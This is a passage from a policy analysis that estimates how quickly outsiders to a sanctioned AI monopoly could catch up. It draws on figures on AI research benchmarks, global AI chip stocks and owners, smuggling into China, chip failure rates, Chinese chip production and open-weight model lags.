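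Each model was scored against the best human attempt at the task, so a model that reached the same result in half the chip time scored 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 0.03. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025.

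The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months. Opus 5.5's results were 14 per cent better than the best expert's, measured from a deliberately weak starting solution. The recent gains in TasteVal therefore come mainly from reaching good results in fewer hours of chip time.

Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a newly invented component. The models mostly tuned or combined known methods. The human experts did the same, and Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented components in their submissions either, so the tasks may have offered little reason to invent anything.

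TasteVal leaves out some of the hardest parts of research, because its tasks came with a clear problem and a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, two Claude models' scores fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models also did not have to choose which problems were worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to that by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers.

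Outsiders would therefore still need some people who can choose a direction and notice when results are misleading. How long this will last is uncertain. Lifland and colleagues expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, an AI company will be able to do better in 2027 with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. A sanctioned project with such a system would then need to keep most of its human staff only to stop them from working for someone else.

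### How much help could outsiders get?

Anthropic's employees use unreleased models and have a great many chips to run them on. Outsiders would have to rely on open-weight models unless they could steal or build something better. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) found one of these, Kimi K3, competitive with closed models on a benchmark other than TasteVal. On TasteVal, Kimi K3 scored 0.45 and GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, scored 0.59. TasteVal compares models with the best of several experts, so an ordinary expert would also score below 1.

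If the doubling time is three months, Kimi K3 is about seven months behind Opus 5.5. It came closer in the quality of its final results, which were 89 per cent as good as the best expert's. A patient outsider could accept the slower progress. TasteVal's experiments are small, which makes it a doubtful guide to research at a leading company, but they are fairly similar to what a group with few chips could run.

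Kimi K3 scores close to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in early 2026. In a survey published that May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. That range is a reasonable guess at what skilled outsiders could gain from today's open-weight models, although METR suspects the answers may be too high.

Greenblatt's formula gives a rough idea of whether such help could make up for missing researchers. The table assumes that compute requirements would otherwise fall tenfold a year, that losing half the researchers has the same effect as halving everyone's speed, and that new ideas do not become harder to find. It leaves out the shortage of chips for experiments.

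| Researchers outsiders keep | Speed-up from AI | Pace of progress | Years to close a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 100% | 2.0 |
| Half | None | 68% | 2.9 |
| Half | 2 times | 100% | 2.0 |
| A tenth | None | 28% | 7.1 |
| A tenth | 2 times | 41% | 4.8 |
| A tenth | 2.6 times | 48% | 4.2 |
| A tenth | 10 times | 100% | 2.0 |

On these assumptions, open-weight models could make up for losing half of the researchers, but outsiders would need help on the scale of Cotra's estimate to make up for losing nine tenths. The formula probably overstates the harm from losing average researchers, because those who remain can drop the least promising work. It could understate the harm if the project hired the few people who knew which work was promising.

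AI assistance also uses chips that could run experiments. In TasteVal, 40 hours on an H100 cost $100, so most of the $282 for an attempt by Opus 5.5 paid for the AI agents. The agents' price includes the providers' profits, and agents would be a smaller share of the cost in larger experiments. But outsiders who saved chips by reducing the model's reasoning would get worse advice. Claude Opus 5.0 scored 1.29 at its highest reasoning setting and 0.58 at its lowest.

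Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that leading companies run their AI systems with about 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users. A covert programme with thousands of chips would have far more compute than an ordinary user, but it could not fully copy Anthropic's way of working.

If a monopoly hired about half of the capable researchers, outsiders would probably take only a few months to a year longer to close each 100-fold compute gap, assuming compute requirements would otherwise fall tenfold a year. Open-weight models could eliminate even that delay. Lost talent is therefore not a reason to lower the previous estimate that compute requirements fall 1.5- to 5-fold a year for outsiders who have a few thousand chips and make their own discoveries. The estimate might need to be raised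 if outsiders obtained models as useful as those Anthropic now uses internally.

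## How many AI chips exist, and who would hold those outside the project?

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips with the combined processing speed of about 20 million H100s. If sales have kept growing at their recent rate, the total will pass 50 million by the end of 2026. The share held outside the sanctioned project could be tiny or about a quarter, depending on which states join.

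### Counting the world's chips

Nobody keeps a complete register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates the total from sales. Its open database, *AI Chip Sales*, covers dedicated AI chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei, which together supply the large majority of the world's AI computing power. For Nvidia, Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, mostly based on what Nvidia tells investors, and then divides by estimated prices to get the number of chips sold. Nvidia has also disclosed its total shipments of two recent chip generations, so its figures are the most reliable. Amazon's are the least reliable because few analysts follow its chips.

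For most of the database's 90 per cent intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have worn out, but this makes little difference while the stock is growing so fast.

Epoch AI converts chips to H100e by their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which for an H100 is 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. This is twice the H100's 16-bit speed. The choice of format rarely affects the count, because most chips speed up by about the same factor with shorter numbers. Differences in memory and software matter more and can make two chips with the same rated speed perform differently. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, which depends mainly on raw speed.

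In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100e, using Nvidia data that ended in October 2025. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* put sales through the end of 2025 at about 20 million. About 16 million of these were in operation, assuming that chips take three months to install. Most of the increase since January came from one more quarter of sales. Voronoi's chart *Ranked* shows that in the last three months of 2025, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000, for a total of about 4.5 million.

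The computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing somewhat more slowly than before. Emberson reported in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that it had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year. The earlier figure was higher because it included a surge in 2023.

If sales grew 2.5-fold a year from the 4.5 million H100e sold in late 2025, buyers would receive another 33 million during 2026. The world total would then be about 53 million at the end of the year, with about 42 million in operation. Shipments from Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips (TPUs), fit this extrapolation. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, or 22 per cent of the 9 million extrapolated for that quarter. Google's share in late 2025 was also 22 per cent.

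Because of this growth, delaying a monopoly would shorten its race-free period. If outsiders' share of the world's chips stays the same, each year of delay gives them about 2.5 times as many chips. That shortens the period by about five months at a tenfold catch-up rate and ten months at a threefold rate, in addition to the time lost because compute requirements keep falling. Each year of delay should shorten it by less as factories reach their limits. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, projects that growth in the world's AI computing capacity, measured by its power supply, will slow to 1.25-fold a year by 2031.

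### Owners, users and locations

Most of these chips belong to a few American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that came from its TPUs. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, less than any of the largest American owners.

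The companies that train frontier models often own few of the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google owns the most AI chips, but Google DeepMind must share them with Google's cloud customers and other products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore separately counts the chips that each of five leading developers could use in December 2025.

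| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI figure rests on the best evidence because the company has disclosed how much power its computers draw, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are so wide because Epoch AI had to guess how their parent companies divide their chips.

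Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100e, less than two fifths of the total in operation. The remaining 10 million or so served other cloud customers and other kinds of AI. A monopoly that took over only the leading laboratories would therefore leave most of the world's AI chips outside its control, and any cloud customer with enough money could rent some of them for a training run. A government that instead regulated the five largest owners would reach 71 per cent of the chips, but it would have to make those companies check how their customers used them.

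Location is the safest basis for counting which chips are outside the monopoly, because a government can seize chips on its territory regardless of who owns or uses them. For example, an American company may own a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese developer, but if Malaysia stayed outside the monopoly, its government could seize the building. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil in May 2025.

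### From chips to training compute

Chips in a large training run spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so a reasonable assumption is that an H100 achieves 40 per cent of its 16-bit speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, which gives:

**10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP per H100e per year**

Leading developers now train partly in 8-bit arithmetic, which could as much as double the yield.

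Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e could perform 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, so training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP would use less than 1 per cent of that. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing power about equally between serving users and research of all kinds. Outsiders who cared only about reaching the danger threshold could stop serving customers and put a much larger share of their chips into one training run.

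### A US-led project without China

If the United States and every other state with many AI chips joined a monopoly and China stayed out, the chips outside the monopoly would be those in China. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024, according to a New York Times article quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. Their stock grew about 2.2-fold a year, more slowly than the world total. During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power as measured by rated speed, though its chips may perform less well in practice.

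Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI power capacity at 11.5 per cent but its share of H100e at only about 5 per cent, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. The lower figure is the relevant one for training compute.

None of these figures includes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number in two ways. The first starts with indictments and news investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100e had gone missing or been diverted by the end of 2025. Epoch AI discounts cases that may be false or in which the chips may never have reached China. It then adds an allowance for undetected smuggling by assuming that the authorities and journalists found about a quarter of the total, though the share could be from 10 to 80 per cent. This gives a median of 530,000 H100e. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in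 China by the volume each probably handled, and gives 700,000 H100e.

The combined estimate is that AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s have been smuggled into China, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. At the upper end of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power.

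Earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 103,000 H100e for 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 159,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. The three studies largely agree on the number of chips, but Epoch AI's estimate is higher because it assumes that more of them were recent models, such as Nvidia's B200, which counts as about 2.5 H100s. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both built on the think tank's work. In the first method, about 90 per cent of the alleged total also comes from just two alleged schemes, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed.

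China had an estimated total of about 1.8 million H100e in legal and smuggled chips at the end of 2025 (range roughly 1.5 to 2.8 million), or 9 per cent of the world total. These chips could perform 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year.

The smuggled stock has probably grown a good deal since then. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published in December by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the firm's data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. That would be about 1.4 million H100e if the chips provide as much computing power per watt as Epoch AI found for OpenAI, twice Epoch AI's median estimate for a year earlier.

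Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of that gap has ordinary explanations, since China records where goods were made and Taiwan records their next destination, and the category includes ordinary servers. But the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and normally only AI servers cost that much. Nanos and colleagues value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. That would buy about 600,000 H100e at the prices in the Supermicro case, or perhaps 300,000 if the $11 billion includes the usual black-market mark-up. Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 gives a total of 1 to 1.3 million, which is close to the figure derived from electricity.

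If China's legal stock also kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would reach 2.5 million H100e by the end of 2026. With the smuggled chips, the total would be about 3.7 million. This rough extrapolation could be too low if China has imported many chips under a rule published in January in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register (2026). The rule allows American companies to sell China some advanced chips, provided that they ship less than half as much of a product to China as to customers in the United States.

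### Chips that China rents

Chinese companies also use chips in other countries. BIS (2026), the US export-control agency, confirmed in May that a company headquartered in China needs a licence to obtain advanced American chips, even for a site abroad. But until November, Chinese developers could legally rent such chips from foreign data centres. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of US technology controls, explains that a new American rule closes this loophole and requires licences for chip exports to five countries with a high risk of diversion, mostly in Southeast Asia.

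Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against chip renting and smuggling, together with an end to licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, would widen the American lead in AI computing power in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. The estimate compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including rented and smuggled chips. If the United States has three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, Chinese firms could use about an eighth of the world total without these measures and a sixteenth with them.

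An eighth of a world total of 53 million H100e would be 6.6 million, almost 3 million more than the estimated 3.7 million inside China. The difference is a crude estimate of how much Chinese firms might rent. It combines figures from several organisations that count differently, so the true amount could easily be half or double that.

Rhodium Group expects China's own chip production to matter more than American enforcement by 2030. With strict controls, the American lead would be 17-fold if Chinese production grows slowly and fivefold if it grows fast. If Washington instead lets Chinese firms rent from large American cloud companies, those leads would fall to fivefold and threefold. Chinese production is still small. The Institute for Progress, an American research organisation, estimates that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing power as the United States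 in 2026, according to a Hudson Institute text by Feith.

Founding a US-led monopoly would cut off most of this rented capacity if the host countries were members. If they were not, China could keep renting there, or the hosts could use the chips themselves. Even the threat of enforcement moves chips between users. After the November rule, some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants reportedly tried to sell their Nvidia chips, according to Nanos and colleagues. Those chips will probably go to other users, and only a register of buyers could show whether those users are outsiders.

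Halving the computing power available to Chinese firms would add only about four months to the race-free period at a catch-up rate of ten, and about eight months at a rate of three, so the gain from enforcement is smaller than the political dispute over it might suggest.

### A joint US–Chinese project without other states

A project run by the United States and China alone would leave more chips outside it than one that excluded only China. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and China has 9 per cent, which leaves about 16 per cent, or 3.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. Together, these chips could perform 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. Europe 2031 gives figures that add up to the same share, with 5 per cent for Europe and 11 per cent for the rest of the world, though the second figure is a forecast for the end of the decade.

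But these chips are spread over dozens of countries, most of which have no common AI programme. Europe's 5 per cent, about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, was divided among many countries and companies. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that all the major AI data centres reported in Europe appear to contain less computing power than the single cluster Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. They found no large working concentration of AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea. A single outsider under this arrangement would therefore have far fewer chips than China.

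American companies own many of the data centres abroad, which gives the US government some influence over them. It could order the owners to refuse large training runs or to stop maintaining the machines. But a host government could still seize the chips if it wanted them badly enough.

The excluded states also plan to build large AI data centres. The United Arab Emirates has announced 5 gigawatts of capacity, India and South Korea about 4 or 5 each, and Saudi Arabia 3.5. Europe's capacity could grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031. With the chips OpenAI was using in 2025, 5 gigawatts would power about 4.6 million H100e, more than the estimate for all of China at the end of 2026. Companies may never build some of these sites, and a joint American and Chinese project could refuse to supply the chips. If the project waited several years to refuse, it might face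 several outsiders as well equipped as China is now.

### Near-universal membership

If nearly every state joined, outsiders would have only chips that inspectors had missed and clusters too small for the rules to cover. The hidden share is hard to estimate because no such inspection regime has existed, but smuggling to China offers one comparison. The publicly alleged cases alone account for about 1.5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, the same share that Plan A assumes a cheating government could hide. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is about 3 per cent, and its interval extends to 8 per cent.

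The comparison probably exaggerates what could stay hidden under an agreement that included China. Chinese law does not forbid the resale of these chips, so dealers had to hide them from American officials but not from their own government. If Beijing were a member and wanted the agreement to work, it could require the chips' owners to declare them. It could also help to hide them, and American inspectors would then have trouble proving that any were missing. Sales estimates based on revenue and average prices are far too imprecise to reveal a gap of 600,000 H100e, which is 3 per cent of the world total, so inspectors would need the manufacturers' shipping records.

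News reports on the Chinese black market also suggest how many chips a small group might get. One dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. If the chips were all H100s, 300 of them could perform 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, about as much as training DeepSeek-R1 required, and 2,000 could perform 2.5 × 10²⁵. Even the larger cluster would need four years to match a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

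### Which membership leaves outsiders the least?

The table shows how much training compute each excluded stock would provide if outsiders used every chip for training all year. The figures for the end of 2026 are based on a world total of 53 million H100e and an unchanged share for states other than the United States and China.

| Chips outside the project | End of 2025 (H100e) | FLOP per year | End of 2026, extrapolated (H100e) | FLOP per year |
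|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.8 million | 2.3 × 10²⁸ | 3.7 million | 4.7 × 10²⁸ |
| All states except the US and China | 3.2 million | 4.0 × 10²⁸ | 8.5 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ |
| All states except the US | 5.0 million | 6.3 × 10²⁸ | 12 million | 1.5 × 10²⁹ |
| Hidden chips, 3% of the world total | 600,000 | 7.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 million | 2.0 × 10²⁸ |
| One hidden cluster | 2,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |

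Hardware limits could give a US-led project that excluded China a race-free period only if reaching the danger threshold took far more compute than any model trained so far. One per cent of the chips in China at the end of 2026 could perform almost 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, more than Nesov's guess for Claude Fable 5.0. Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed somewhat behind the American leaders, so the size of the final training run is probably not their main difficulty. They also need chips for experiments and customers, and must find methods that work.

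The annual totals are upper limits for S, because a state's chips belong to many companies, are spread across many buildings and include several incompatible types. If China put a tenth of its stock into a single year-long run at the end of 2026, S would be 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bringing chips together would be harder for a hidden programme, which would have to do it unnoticed.

Whether outsiders can pool their chips matters more than exactly how many they have. At a tenfold catch-up rate, the race-free period would last only about four months longer with 3 per cent of the world's chips hidden outside the project than with China openly excluded, if one government controlled all the hidden chips and could use them together. It would last more than three years longer if inspectors could prevent any outsider from using more than 2,000 chips at once.

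## Can outsiders keep their chips running and replace them?

The formula for T assumes that the number of chips outside the project stays fixed. In reality, some of those chips break every year, and outsiders may be able to buy or make others. If a share d of the stock fails each year and nobody replaces it, the formula becomes:

**T = ln(C/S) / (ln(g) + ln(1 − d))**

The added term is negative, so failures lengthen the race-free period. The size of the effect depends on the failure rate, and claims about that rate vary widely.

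### How often AI chips fail

Some people who discuss AI agreements assume that most AI chips break after about five years of use, which implies that at least 13 per cent fail each year. A shorter estimate spread after Tom's Hardware reported an unnamed Google specialist's opinion that busy data-centre chips last one to two years, or three at most. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced the quotation to an anonymous investor's social media post, which apparently took it from a paid interview. Goedecke doubts that the specialist had seen Google's failure records, because someone who had could have given the failure rate.

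*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a paper from Meta, has better data. It reports that a training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and that problems with the chips caused 58.7 per cent of them. TrendForce, a market research firm, quotes an estimate, based on the chip and memory failures, that about 9 per cent of chips would be lost each year. But the estimate counts every such interruption as a dead chip, and many chips that stop a training run work again after a restart.

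Restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 per cent of failures in 19 large training jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance and 73 per cent in a study of a 256-chip cluster, according to figures cited in *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from these interruptions. Other faults need a reset or a repair. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) tracked 1,168 Nvidia chips at the University of Illinois for 855 days. Resets and reboots cleared many of the errors, and the servers were available 99.5 per cent of the time.

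The newest chips don't seem to fail much more often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) counted 17 failures in 55 days among 504 of Nvidia's B200s, or 0.22 per chip per year, compared with 0.17 in the Llama 3 run. With so few failures, the difference could be due to chance. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites less encouraging figures from IBM, where hardware failed at a rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month and many of the faults had to be repaired by the vendor. Outsiders might have no vendor to call, so a fault that would put an ordinary customer's machine out of service for a few weeks could put theirs out of service permanently.

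The longest record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran for nearly seven years. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues studied its 18,688 Nvidia chips in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020). Goedecke notes that more than 95 per cent of the chips in the best-cooled section of the cabinets survived for three years. After six years, more than 90 per cent were still working in the coolest positions and more than 60 per cent in the warmest, which implies annual losses of at most about 2 per cent in the coolest positions and 8 per cent in the warmest. Titan is an imperfect guide because its chips drew less power than today's and its operators had to rework the hardware three times. A hidden data centre with improvised cooling could lose chips faster.

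The experiment closest to an outsider's situation is *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which ran a cluster of 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s, a design about eight years old, for a year without support from the manufacturer. Of 58 incidents, 50 needed only a reset. The other eight required new parts: five processors, two network cards and one V100. Less than 1 per cent of the AI chips failed, and the other broken parts were ordinary computer components that anyone can buy. However, Cao and colleagues had tested the chips beforehand and discarded weak ones, and they used the cluster to run models, not to train them.

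Lighter work probably extends a chip's life. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) compares two Meta clusters with the same design. One had 6.5 failures per thousand server-days and the other 2.34, and technicians replaced chips about three times as often in the first. Both clusters were busy about 85 per cent of the time, so idle hours cannot explain the difference. Kokolis and colleagues suspect that the first cluster's jobs strained its chips more.

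An annual loss of 1 to 10 per cent fits these data better than the claim that most chips fail within five years. An annual loss of 15 per cent, which would leave 44 per cent of the chips after five years, is a reasonable pessimistic assumption for a group with poor cooling and no spare parts.

Failures also waste time, because one faulty chip can halt a whole training run. This mainly affects very large clusters, so an outsider with a few thousand chips would lose little time. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a Meta job on about 32,000 chips still spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training. With 100,000 chips, they expected a failure every 18 minutes and only 44 per cent useful time. A new recovery method raised that share to 80 per cent.

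### Old chips and obsolete chips

Companies usually stop using a chip for frontier training long before it breaks. Epoch AI looked at five designs, starting with the V100, and found a median of 3.9 years (range 2.3 to 4.5) between a design's release and the last frontier model trained on it. These figures reflect when leading developers moved to better chips, so they don't measure how long the old ones kept working.

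Electricity is one reason data centres replace chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with a fixed power supply can earn more by giving that power to newer chips, which do more work per watt. Goedecke's example is Nvidia's B100, which supposedly draws twice the power of the older A100 but does five times the work. An outsider who cannot get a B100 has no reason to discard an A100. An H100 that still works in ten years will be as fast as it is today, and better methods will have made each operation more useful.

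Old chips make a project more expensive and easier to detect. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, the V100s used roughly 2.5 times as much electricity as an H100 for the same output with a small model, and about 30 times as much with a larger one. The larger model had to be spread over many V100s because each has little memory.

Retired chips can also replace broken ones. Data centres phase out many of their chips after about three years, and by March 2026 a V100 cost about $60 when bought in bulk. A complete cluster of 128 V100s cost $22,000, less than a twentieth of the price of new chips with the same rated speed. That speed equals that of 16 H100s, which is MIRI's limit for unmonitored clusters. The cluster's slow connections and small memories would make it much worse for training than 16 H100s. Still, inspectors who track only new chips would miss a cheap source of replacements.

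### Making new chips

A state that wants to make modern AI chips needs four things that few companies can supply. *Lithography* machines print the circuits on silicon. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. An advanced factory then turns the silicon into *logic dies*, the pieces that do the calculations. Taiwan's TSMC leads this work. Each AI chip also needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of fast memory that come mostly from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung. Finally, a packaging plant joins the logic and the memory into one device.

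China has domestic substitutes for most of these steps, but they are worse. Its leading chip factory operator, SMIC, cannot buy EUV machines. According to McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, this has left SMIC stuck at a generation of technology that Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect China won't produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Tom's Hardware notes that sanctions also bar Huawei from TSMC's advanced packaging lines.

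In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) identified high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the main limit on production of Huawei's Ascend chips. McGuire cites an estimate by their firm, SemiAnalysis, that Huawei could produce 1.5 million logic dies in 2025 but had only enough memory to finish 200,000 to 300,000 chips. Some of the dies were made outside China. TSMC illicitly made almost three million for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, so today's output may overstate what Chinese factories can do alone.

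Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with about 6 million from Nvidia. Nvidia's best chip is also about seven times as fast as Huawei's, so Huawei will produce roughly 4 per cent as much computing power. McGuire's aggressive scenario also gives 4 per cent for 2026, then 2 per cent for 2027, while his median scenario falls to 1 per cent by 2027. The Institute for Progress (IFP) put the share for 2025 at 1 to 4 per cent of American output in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Its estimate for 2026 was 1 to 2 per cent.

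Other figures seem to suggest the opposite. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), a second-hand summary of data from the research firm IDC, says that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, 86 per cent more than a year earlier. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Chinese-designed chips now make up more than half of China's AI chip market. IFP quotes a forecast that SMIC will make 2.75 times as many Ascend dies in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first.

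The two sets of figures are compatible. Chinese companies can gain market share at home because American rules keep Nvidia's best chips out, and their output can grow quickly while Nvidia's grows faster. Sources disagree about how far Huawei can improve its chips without better lithography. Huawei's chairman has promised to double computing power with each yearly release, according to InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*. Somala and Bye think larger chips and new designs will bring substantial gains but leave Huawei about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

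During the race-free period, the amount of computing power Huawei produces matters more than how its output compares with America's. Its flagship chip for 2026 is about half as fast as an H100, so making 1.5 million of them in a year would add about 750,000 H100e. If China has 3.7 million H100e at the end of 2026 and loses a pessimistic 15 per cent a year, it will need about 560,000 H100e to replace the first year's losses. Huawei alone could therefore keep China's stock growing. If production stayed at 750,000 H100e a year, the stock would grow until annual losses matched production, which would happen at 5 million H100e if China lost 15 per cent a year, or 15 million if it lost 5 per cent.

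These totals probably overstate China's training capacity. McGuire cites DeepSeek's finding that Huawei's Ascend 910C has 60 per cent of the performance of an H100. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented. Chinese developers therefore still prefer Western chips for training, though they could use domestic ones at a higher cost.

### How membership affects supply

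A monopoly that included the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would control EUV machines, the leading factories, most HBM and many of the specialised materials that chipmakers need. It could deny these to China, along with spare parts for the foreign machines already in Chinese factories. But China would keep those factories, its own memory industry and its stockpiled dies, so the monopoly could slow the growth of China's stock of chips but could not make it shrink.

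If China also joined, hardly anyone outside could make advanced AI chips. Outsiders would have to rely on hidden stocks, smuggling and second-hand hardware, and their supply would shrink unless they could get enough chips to replace those that broke.

A project run by the United States and China alone would leave TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung and ASML in excluded countries. American companies design most of the chips and supply some of the manufacturing equipment, so the US government could disrupt production for a time. But the excluded countries together would be much better able to replace their chips than China is today.

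### Wear against better methods

Even if outsiders cannot replace any chips, better training methods usually outweigh the losses. A stock that loses 15 per cent a year halves in about 4.3 years. At a catch-up rate of 3, the compute needed for a given capability falls about 108-fold in that time. Outsiders would then have half as many chips, but could train a model that at the start would have required 54 times as much compute as their full stock could supply.

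The table applies the adjusted formula to a 100-fold gap, assuming no replacements.

| Catch-up rate (g) | No chips lost | 5% lost a year | 15% lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 2.2 years |
| 3 | 4.2 years | 4.4 years | 4.9 years |
| 1.5 | 11 years | 13 years | 19 years |
| 1.2 | 25 years | 35 years | More than 200 years |

At a catch-up rate of 10, chip wear adds less than two months to the time outsiders need to catch up, even on the pessimistic assumption of a 15 per cent loss. At a rate of 3, it adds about nine months. A planner can ignore wear in both cases because the uncertainty about the catch-up rate, g, matters far more. At 1.5, the low end of the range for outsiders who must make their own discoveries, the same loss adds more than seven years. Below about 1.18, outsiders never close the gap, because they lose chips faster than better methods can compensate.

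Wear therefore matters most for an agreement like MIRI's, which would suppress research and might last for decades. After 20 years, outsiders who lost 15 per cent of their chips each year would have 4 per cent left, while those who lost 5 per cent would have 36 per cent. Nobody has run a large AI cluster for close to that long, and failure rates could rise as chips age.

Outsiders could also slow the wear by using their chips less. A group that expects to learn better methods from others can leave most of its chips switched off until it is ready for the final training run. But if it has to find those methods itself, it must run experiments, which wear out the chips it will need later.

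## Can outsiders copy the project's models and methods?

Outsiders need less research and computing power if they can copy existing models and methods. They can download open-weight models, train their own models on a stronger model's answers (distillation), steal a model outright, or learn methods from papers, leaks and former staff. To use a downloaded or stolen model, they need only enough chips to run it, while distillation and borrowed methods reduce the computing power needed to train a new one. A sanctioned project could keep its own models and research secret, but it could not take back anything outsiders already had.

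### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on a combined index of benchmarks between January and May 2026, similar to the gap in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's overview, *Open-weight models*, gives an earlier estimate of about three months, from October 2025.

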